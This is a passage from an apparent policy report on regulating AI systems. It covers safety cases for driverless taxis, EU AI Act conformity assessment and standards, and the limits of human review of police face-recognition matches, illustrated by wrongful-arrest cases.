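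The maker also knows its own system best, so it should be able to find weaknesses that a regulator's list of tests would miss. Uber's designers, for example, had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A standard braking test with a dummy at a crosswalk would not have revealed this, but someone who had to defend the claim "the car responds safely to pedestrians" might have asked where pedestrians cross.

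Fixed tests also depend on assumptions about how a vehicle works. The night-time safety case relies on the taxi having a separate pedestrian detector whose output engineers can measure. An end-to-end system, in which one network does the whole task, may have no such output, so the maker would have to base its claims on the behaviour of the whole car. The UN rules allow this, but Japan has warned that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the causes of accidents. It wants the UN group to consider specific requirements for them.

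Software updates are another reason to require more than a pre-sale test. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval is poorly suited to vehicles whose behaviour changes with each update. A manufacturer can revise its safety case when the software changes, but someone then has to check the revision.

Finally, the safety case made agreement between countries easier, because it suits both European approval by an authority and American self-certification.

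### The case against

#### Looking for confirmation

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because this makes them look for hazards they have missed.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, written mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for decades,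 and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left many hazards open or unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

One remedy is to have a second team write a case that the system is dangerous, and give both cases to the assessor. The second team would need access to the maker's data and a reason to try hard, such as payment for each serious gap it finds.

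#### Assessors who can't say no

An assessor has clear grounds to refuse approval when a vehicle does badly in a fixed test. To reject a safety case, the assessor has to find a flaw in a long argument by people who know the vehicle better, then defend the refusal against a company that has invested billions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess these systems in the full range of complex situations.

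The treaty adds to this problem because one country's approval is valid in the others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph about the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles. The UK replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A weak authority could therefore put people at risk in countries whose own assessors would have refused to approve the vehicle.

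Proposed changes to the official guidance may also make audits less demanding. One would replace a sentence about actively developing staff's competence through structured training with a reference to "the existence and maintenance" of training plans, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another would replace "effective communication channels" with "the existence of communication channels". The changes are meant to streamline the text, and it is easier to check that a plan exists than that it works, but the Nimrod had plenty of documents and they did not make it safe.

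#### No floor

The Alliance mainly objects that regulating a company's internal processes "does not establish a safety performance floor". Two makers could have equally good management systems and well-argued safety cases while one maker's taxis fail to detect ten times as many pedestrians as the other's. The Alliance adds that the outcome depends on the judgement of the people involved, and that third-party review doesn't make it less subjective.

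The point about a floor is correct, although carmakers have an interest in lighter regulation. The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver has no agreed measure, so an assessor can't easily use it to reject a vehicle. The term "performance-based" is also disputed. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run driver and vehicle licensing in North America, praised the draft for focusing on performance-based requirements, while the Alliance complained that much of it was not performance-based.

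Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more definite. Regulators can set metrics and checklists that show a vehicle is "safe enough", or they can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. Better definitions would help assessors judge an argument, but only metrics would set the minimum standard the Alliance wants.

Regulators can require both minimum tests and a safety case. The EU's rules, for example, combine documentation with tests, including one in which a pedestrian crosses in plain view. A car that hits the pedestrian fails, however good its safety case is. Regulators could also publish an accepted method of showing compliance and let makers use a different one if they demonstrate that it is equally safe. Combining tests with a safety case seems better than using either alone, because the tests would stop clearly inadequate cars and the safety case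 would cover situations the tests leave out.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases improve safety. The longest experience with them comes from the North Sea. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began to require a safety case for every offshore installation. Serious leaks of oil and gas later became less frequent, and UK waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But the UK also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies improved their equipment. There was no comparable group of platforms without safety cases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the safety cases.

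The Nimrod review is evidence about what a good safety case could have done, but it was made in hindsight and covers a single accident. Haddon-Cave recommended that the military keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start from the dangers.

The safety records of driverless taxis don't show what difference a safety case makes either. Waymo uses a safety case, and its taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cruise also used one, and publicly described it and its safety management system in 2022, the year before one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The two companies differed in many other ways that could explain their different records.

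Researchers could test directly whether safety cases help assessors. They could take a well-understood system, secretly add dangerous faults, and give one group of assessors a safety case and another group only the test results, then compare how many faults each group found. This would not measure whether writing a safety case makes engineers design a safer product.

### A safety case for a police face search

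A police force could write a safety case for its use of face recognition. The main claim would have to cover the whole procedure, because officers, not the software, make the arrests. It might read, "When our officers search the Police National Database with a picture from a street camera and follow these rules, fewer than one search in 100,000 leads to the arrest of the wrong person, and the risk is not much higher for any group." The number is only an example, and choosing it would be controversial.

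The force would then need to support several smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence available | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software rarely returns a stranger at the chosen threshold | The National Physical Laboratory's tests | Most of the test pictures were sharp and front-facing |
| Officers reject most strangers that it returns | Training records | Training does not show how often officers are right |
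| Officers never arrest anyone on a match alone | Written policy and arrest files | The files may not mention that a search came first |
| No group faces a much higher risk | Error rates by ethnicity, sex and age | The police search for some groups more often than others |

The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the others. A laboratory can measure how often the software returns the wrong people by running a few thousand test searches, but the force would have to follow real searches through to arrest and beyond to find out how often the whole procedure fails. Police forces could collect this information, and the need to do so may be the best reason to write the safety case. Even a convincing safety case would cover only the risk of arresting the wrong person.

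Someone also has to accept the risk that remains. For a driverless taxi in Europe, an approval authority does this on behalf of the public. The supplier of face recognition software can't do it, because it doesn't control which pictures officers use or what they do with the results. A chief constable controls both, but the force benefits from the leads while other people bear the risk of a false match. When UK police chiefs reversed the move to a stricter threshold in 2024, they in effect accepted a higher risk for women, Black people and younger people, none of whom had a say.

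Under UK data protection law, a police force must assess the risks of such a system and consult the ICO before using it if a high risk would remain. The ICO advises the force and can take enforcement action, but it doesn't approve systems as a vehicle authority does. The oversight body that the UK government proposed in November 2026 would be better placed to accept or refuse the risk if Parliament also gave it the power to stop a search system before the police use it.

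## Who checks: conformity assessment and technical standards

A safety case protects the public only if someone competent reads it and has the power to reject it. That reviewer may be a public authority, a private company or the manufacturer, depending mainly on the law that covers the product and only partly on how dangerous its AI is.

### US self-certification

US law requires carmakers to certify that each new vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The maker decides how to test the car, then attaches a label declaring that it complies. NHTSA doesn't examine the car first, but it buys some models from dealers and tests them. It can order a recall if a car doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect.

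The driving software is the most important part of a driverless taxi to check, but no federal standard measures how well it drives through traffic. The maker therefore certifies the brakes but not the software's decisions about when to use them. NHTSA can treat dangerous driving software as a defect, but usually only after something has gone wrong on the road.

Some states add their own check. In California, a company needs one permit to run cars without a driver and another to charge passengers for rides. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The suspension stopped the taxis before the federal recall, which Cruise issued for their software in November.

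Self-certification gets new designs onto the road quickly and leaves responsibility clearly with the maker. It works well for brakes, because anyone with a test track can repeat the measurement, but outsiders can't easily repeat the millions of simulated runs used to test a driverless taxi.

### Type approval in Europe, the UK and China

In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell a car until an approval authority in one member state has approved its type. A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, runs or witnesses the tests. The other member states must accept the certificate. The manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type, and the authority checks that the factory's cars continue to match it.

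The maker chooses the country and pays for the tests, which gives authorities and technical services a reason to be lenient. Tests can also miss cheating. European authorities approved millions of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Researchers in the US exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. In 2018 the EU gave the Commission the power to test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

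Type approval doesn't settle where a driverless car may run. Germany, for example, also requires the regional authority to approve the operating area. As adopted in 2022, the EU's rules for driverless vehicles covered only small series of at most 1,500 cars per type per year.

In the UK, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will need government authorisation as self-driving in addition to ordinary type approval, and a named company will be responsible for how it drives. A company that runs vehicles with no one in charge on board will also need an operator's licence. The government plans to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

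China's industry ministry must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold, and the ministry has introduced automated driving through pilot programmes. In December 2025 it approved the first two models that can drive themselves on specified roads, with a driver ready to take over. City authorities license driverless taxis separately.

### Review of medical devices

In the US, a program that reads medical scans needs approval from a public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. Most such programs go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its program is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and the new one must not raise different questions of safety.

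If nothing comparable exists, the maker can use the De Novo procedure. The agency then weighs the program's benefits and risks directly, and later makers can use the program as their comparison. IDx-DR, the eye-disease program, took this route in 2018. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger clinical evidence.

Comparing a new product with an earlier one makes review quicker, but standards can slip over time. If each new program is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, after five steps a program could miss ten more of every hundred cases than the original did. Reviewers can prevent this by also looking at absolute performance.

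In the EU, makers of the lowest-risk medical devices assess their own products. Software that informs a diagnosis usually falls into a higher class, which requires assessment by a private organisation called a notified body. The maker chooses the body and pays it.

### Two ways into the high-risk class

The EU's AI Act mostly adds to these product laws instead of replacing them. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the Act.

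An AI system can fall into the class through product law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside assessment. AI that reads medical scans usually qualifies.

The other way is through the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A provider can keep a listed system out of the high-risk class by documenting why it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems belong in the class.

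### Article 43

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two conformity assessment procedures for biometric systems on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, documentation and design process against the Act, then declares that the system complies. Under the other procedure, a notified body examines the quality management and documentation. It can also inspect the training and test data and run its own tests, and it returns later for audits.

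A provider of biometric systems may choose internal control only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications (the Commission's own technical rules). If neither exists, or the provider applies only part of a standard, it needs a notified body. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, a notified body assesses the restricted part.

For systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which normally monitors products after sale, acts as the notified body. In police cases this is usually the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. It has no commercial reason to please the supplier, but it may lack staff who can test a face search system. If the system later causes harm, the same authority may also have to investigate a product it approved. A supplier that fully applies the standards can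 avoid this assessor too by choosing internal control, even when the customer is a police force.

Providers of the other listed systems always assess themselves. For example, a company that sells the police a tool for estimating whether someone will reoffend doesn't need an outside assessor under the Act, however few standards it follows. According to the Act's preamble, this is because outside assessors have limited experience with such systems. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to these systems, taking into account how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available.

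### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The legislators' main reason was that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

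Systems already on the market get more time. A supplier that first sells a face-search system in November 2027, before the rules start to apply, can keep selling the same design to private customers without an assessment unless it changes the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police force could use an unassessed one for two years and eight months after the rules start to apply.

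The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with a camera that stops a robot arm when a worker approaches. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, such as a camera that looks for scratches on finished parts, doesn't count. But AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts, which limits how much a maker can gain by describing the system's purpose differently.

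Machinery has joined vehicles and aircraft in the part of the Act that leaves products almost entirely to their own laws. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Medical devices did not move, so their makers must satisfy both laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so makers can skip the matching AI Act requirement. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices out as well.

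### The German accreditation experts' critique

Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but wrote in their own names. They mainly object that the AI Act takes its risk classes from product laws that mostly predate AI. If a product law lets the maker assess a product without an outside assessor, an AI safety component in that product is not high-risk, even if adding AI has made the product more dangerous.

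Jacobs and colleagues' clearest example is custom-made medical devices. The device rules require no outside assessment for most of these, including some in the highest risk class. A program built for one patient might therefore escape both outside assessment and the AI Act's high-risk requirements, even if its errors could kill. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the July amendments did not include one.

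Their second objection concerns what assessors examine. Under some product laws, a notified body checks a sample product but not the company's quality management. This is a poor way to assess a system that changes after sale or behaves unpredictably, because much depends on how the company responds to problems. The Commission proposed to require a check of quality management but would have dropped the guaranteed check of the AI system, so some products could have had only the quality management check.

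Auditing a company without testing its products can miss fraud. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited the quality management of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. The auditors had no general duty to test the implants, and PIP hid the silicone from them. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

The final text of Article 43 requires both checks for products that remain directly under the AI Act, which largely answers the second objection. Bodies already notified under product laws may do the new assessments if they meet certain conditions, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amending regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months. On that reading, it would expire six months before most makers need it.

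They also point out that internal control has no equivalent of the follow-up audits that notified bodies carry out, so no outsider routinely checks whether the provider keeps to its own procedures. The point still stands because a provider that has already declared its system compliant has little incentive to look for evidence against it, even if people who work in accreditation might be expected to favour outside assessment.

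### One network in five products

Suppose a company trains one network to turn camera images and scans into lists of numbers, and other companies build five products on it. For each product, the developer adds a final stage and freezes the result. If the shared network handles low contrast badly, all five products could have the same weakness, but they go to different assessors under EU law.

| Product | Legal route | Who checks before use | When the AI requirements apply |
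|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Vehicle type approval | An approval authority | Once the EU writes them into vehicle law |
| Police face search | AI Act, listed use | The supplier, if it fully applies the standards; otherwise the market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| One-to-one matching at an office door | Outside the high-risk class | Nobody under the AI Act | Never |
| Scan reader | Medical-device law and the AI Act | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
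| Factory robot that stops for people | Machinery law | A notified body or the maker | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

The taxi's assessor examines how the whole car drives, so poor detection in low contrast might show up in a test at dusk. The AI Act's requirements won't apply to the taxi until the EU builds them into its vehicle rules. The Act sets no deadline for this.

The supplier could provide the face search to the police without any outside assessment if it fully applies the necessary standards. The low-contrast weakness would then be found only if the supplier looked for it or a standard required a suitable test.

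The Act's list of high-risk systems excludes those that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a camera at an office door that checks whether the person presenting a card is the cardholder. Data protection law still applies to such a system, but no one has to show in advance that it keeps strangers out.

If the employer scrapped the cards and had a camera in the lobby recognise everyone who walked past, the system would perform remote biometric identification and become high-risk, even if the network stayed the same. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the definition of remote biometric identification still depends on people being identified without their active involvement.

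The scan reader gets a single assessment that covers both laws. Its notified body can ask for the training and test data, so it is more likely than the others to trace a weakness to its cause.

The machinery law requires an outside assessment for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers the robot's person detector if its network keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that no longer learns once in use. If it doesn't, the robot's maker may be able to assess the detector itself by following harmonised standards.

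The company that trained the shared network does not have to be checked by an assessor. Under the amended Act, it must agree in writing to give providers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need to comply. But the notified body for the scan reader seems to have no duty to warn the authority that approves the taxi.

In the US, only the scan reader would need federal approval before use.

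### What standards can specify

A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts agrees on how to do or measure something. Following one is normally voluntary. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The standards bodies submit the finished text, the Commission checks it against the law, and it gains legal force when a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described this process in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

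From then on, authorities presume that a product complies with the law if it follows the standard (the "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard covers. For instance, a face search system that follows a cybersecurity standard isn't presumed to have adequate training data. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that the CE marking, which a provider uses to declare compliance, doesn't protect the provider from claims for damages.

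Standards differ in how much compliance with them shows about a product. A process standard sets out how a company should work. For example, it might require a supplier of face-search software to have a procedure for testing accuracy across different groups of people. A test-method standard, such as ISO/IEC 19795 for biometrics, explains how to measure error rates so that different laboratories get comparable results. A performance limit sets the result a product must achieve. EU rules, for instance, require a driverless car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view.

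A supplier can fully meet the first two kinds of standard and still sell a bad product, because neither sets an error limit that the product could fail. For example, a supplier whose face search returns a stranger in one search out of ten meets both standards if it followed its procedures, measured the rate correctly and recorded it.

The AI Act requires biometric systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. If the harmonised standards don't either, a supplier can apply them in full, choose its own error limit and then certify that its system meets it. A single limit for all biometric systems would be hard to justify, because more false matches are tolerable in a search for a missing child than in one that leads to arrests. Standards could set separate limits for different uses, but someone would have to decide how many wrongful stops are acceptable.

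### Which standards are ready

The first finished standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, is a process standard. It describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, including how the provider controls and documents its work over the system's life. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing the Act's standards, announced it in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. According to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert tracker, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

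Applying EN 18286 doesn't entitle suppliers of biometric systems to assess those systems themselves. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but self-assessment depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. In early December 2026, EN 18286 still appeared to be the only cited standard, so a supplier that wanted to certify a face search system early would have needed an outside assessor.

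The other standards are at various stages. The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists publication for January 2027. The Commission must still review and cite each standard after publication, and the rules for biometrics start to apply in December 2027. If the necessary standards miss that date, suppliers of biometric systems will need outside assessors unless the Commission has adopted common specifications.

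To save time, CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for approving standards. Drafts normally go to national standards bodies for comment and then to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the response to a draft is positive, they will skip the vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary, but it could leave a known flaw in a standard while companies rely on it to show that they comply with the law.

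### Accredited but not necessarily notified

Outside assessors also have to be ready. In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to certify biometric systems under the AI Act. Accreditation means a national accreditation body has confirmed an assessor's competence. Before the assessor can assess systems for the EU market, a member state must also designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states.

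The July amendments specify what a notification must cover. A body that assesses face-search systems needs a code for remote biometric identification and probably another for AI that processes images and video. This should prevent a body with experience only in spreadsheet data from certifying a camera system. It is unclear whether any body had been notified for biometrics by early December 2026. This matters less for police systems, because the market surveillance authority assesses them.

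If a shortage left only two or three bodies able to assess biometric systems, suppliers would face long queues, and the Commission would be under pressure to cite standards quickly so that suppliers could assess themselves.

### Should standards committees decide questions of rights?

Unlike a standard for brakes, which mostly settles technical matters, a standard on bias in face searches may also influence how unequally the police can treat people. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. It argued that the process should be open and accountable because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2016 case about building materials. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the public to know who the experts work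 for, which clients the consultants represent and what happens in the meetings.

The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity and that it can't dictate technical content. But it does supervise the work. Seven officials were registered as non-voting observers of the AI committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet the law's requirements, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after it has been cited. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them.

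In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged that the standards could affect fundamental rights and asked whether the Commission could require more openness. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. That finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether standards committees are the right bodies to make these choices.

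The best argument for the standards committees is that legislators can't write test protocols, and without standards each supplier would decide privately what "appropriate" accuracy means. The Commission could write common specifications instead, so a public body would make the decision, but it would probably need many of the same experts.

Engineers could decide how to measure a difference between groups, while elected or publicly accountable bodies decide how large a difference to allow. These decisions overlap somewhat. For example, a committee that adopted the National Physical Laboratory's criterion of statistical significance would also influence how much inequality the police could overlook, because a small test can miss a real difference. Publishing the minutes would at least let outsiders see when a committee makes such a choice and who argued for it.

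## Human oversight as a safeguard

Officials often defend an imperfect system by pointing to the person who checks it. In December 2025, after tests showed bias in the software that searches the Police National Database, the UK's Home Office said that trained staff examine every possible match. If that check works, an assessor can accept software that would be too inaccurate to act on its own, but the assessor then also needs evidence that the check works.

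Human oversight means that a person watches or checks an AI system and can correct it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

Human oversight can take three forms. A person can make the decision with the system's advice, as an officer does when looking through a list of candidate faces, or a pilot when using the runway-detection aid. A person can supervise the system and take over at any moment, as the driver of a self-steering car can. Or a person can review decisions afterwards, as an inspector does when auditing a sample of last year's face searches. Such a review comes too late for anyone already wrongly arrested, but it may reveal a pattern that no single officer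 could see.

### Why a second look should help

An error gets through only if the system makes it and the person accepts it. If $e$ is the chance that the system is wrong, and $a$ is the chance that the person accepts a wrong answer, then

$$\Pr(\text{an error gets through}) = e \times a.$$

Suppose face-search software returns a stranger in 3% of searches for people who are not in the database. If the officers checking the results accept one in 20 of these false matches, the combined error rate is 0.15%, or about one search in 670. If they accept half, the rate is 1.5%, so their check only halves the software's error rate.

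The value of $a$ can be much higher than the person's usual error rate, because systems often go wrong on cases that people also find hard. For $a$ to stay low, the person needs enough time to form an opinion and act on it, and information that does not come from the system. An officer who knows only that the software ranked a face first can do little more than repeat its answer. The person also has to be willing to disagree, even though a detective who rejects the only candidate may have no other lead, and a radiologist who overrules the program may later have to explain a missed cancer.

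People can also get worse at catching errors as the system gets better. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day, she will see about one error every four working weeks. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target object. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. If a software update halves the error rate $e$ but the share of errors the reviewer misses, $a$, doubles, just as many errors get through as before.

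### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police software lists the most similar photographs in the database, and an operator checks them before passing a match to the investigating officer.

David White and colleagues tested a similar task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a photograph with the software's candidates and had to pick the one showing the same person or decide that none did. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so selection and training can help, but practice alone apparently doesn't improve accuracy.

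Those were passport photographs, and pictures from street cameras are usually worse. The task is hard even with good pictures because the software has already removed everyone who is easy to reject.

Knowing the software's answer also affects people's judgement. In 2020, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin showed volunteers pairs of faces. Some pairs had a label giving the result of an earlier check, either the same person or two different people. The volunteers' judgements shifted towards the labels.

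The Federation of American Scientists says that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others, so an officer may share the bias that the human check is supposed to correct. In some experiments, combining a face recognition algorithm's judgement with that of a less accurate person gave worse results than using the algorithm alone.

Experts can still improve accuracy. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that one forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. But the researchers collected the ratings separately and averaged them afterwards, so the algorithm's answer could not influence the examiner in the way it can influence an officer working through a list of candidates.

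### Wrongful arrests

By June 2026, there were 15 known wrongful arrests in the US after false face matches, up from at least nine in March. The later figure comes from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a press release by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents one of the victims. These counts are a poor guide to the error rate, because nobody knows how many cases never became public. For comparison, New York's police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in the first five years they used it.

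Police in these cases usually had plenty of time, so the check failed for other reasons. Robert Dillon's case shows how hard it can be to get independent information. In August 2024, police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. A search using grainy pictures had suggested him, and a restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up.

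The line-up added little independent evidence to the face recognition match. The software had searched a large database for someone who resembled the suspect, and the witness then had to choose between that lookalike and a few random people. The witness could easily pick the lookalike even if he was innocent. Detroit therefore requires police to find other evidence before they put a person identified by face recognition in a line-up.

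According to the ACLU, an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate cameras had not placed Dillon's car near the restaurant. The police left this independent evidence out of their warrant application. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that they had a similarity score of 93%. The score measures only how alike two pictures are, but an officer could easily mistake it for a 93% chance of guilt.

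Other officers made arrests despite contrary evidence. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the woman in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim first described.

In another case, a detective got no match from a poor picture of a suspect, so he searched again with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled. The software had been right to return no match, but the detective, who was supposed to guard against its errors, bypassed that result.

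When Williams was arrested, New York's protocol already required a specialist unit to review matches and allowed detectives to treat them only as leads. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026, ruling that police can't arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. If other courts agree with the ruling, officers will have a stronger reason to look for evidence of their own.

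The problem extends beyond one careless detective. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticises police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, in which deputies handcuffed a supermarket's assistant manager at work and accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online.

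#### The UK

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. They suspected him of a burglary in a city he had never visited, according to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. His solicitor's account, *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026), lists the warning signs. Choudhury lived over 100 miles from the crime and had no convictions. His photograph was more than four years old and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. The solicitor is arguing his client's case, but an officer could have checked all of these facts before the arrest.

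In February, a minister again cited manual safeguards in reply to questions about bias. In March, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026) to ask how the Home Office tracks arrests that follow a wrong identification and how many there have been. Without that number, the Home Office can't show how well the safeguards work.

According to Bot Mutiny, the police inspectorate found in November that some investigators did not know that matches were "intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the data protection regulator, the ICO, had also called for clearer senior oversight and better training.

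### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to warn shop staff about suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the company in 2023. It alleged that, because of false alerts, staff had followed and confronted customers, searched some of them, including an 11-year-old girl, and sometimes called the police.

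The employees could not easily correct the software's mistakes because they had to act before the customer left the shop, usually knew nothing about the person beyond what was in the alert, and had not learned that alerts could be wrong. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or enforced its own standards for picture quality.

Rite Aid also had no procedure for recording false alerts and what employees did about them. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person's photograph, in over 130 shops across the country. Employees in any one shop could not see that these alerts could not all be correct, but someone reviewing alerts from every shop could have spotted it at once. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that bans it from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

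### Two people instead of one

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule will apply from December 2027, along with the Act's other requirements for such systems.

Suppose that each of two officers would accept a wrong match 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will accept it only 4% of the time. But they are looking at the same two faces. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for a camera and a lidar gives

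$$0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.12,$$

so the second officer prevents fewer than half of the errors that the first one lets through. A second officer who sees the first one's answer may add even less. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the software to log both confirmations, but a log with two names in it doesn't show that two people made up their own minds.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The police might therefore need only one person to confirm a match before arresting someone, even though a private company might need two before turning someone away.

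Some flexibility may be justified, since a police station may not have two trained people on duty when a child goes missing at night. An exception limited to urgent searches would have addressed that problem without covering routine ones. Even under the existing exception, police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the result of a search of recorded images, though a brief look by one officer might satisfy that requirement.

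### Supervising a car

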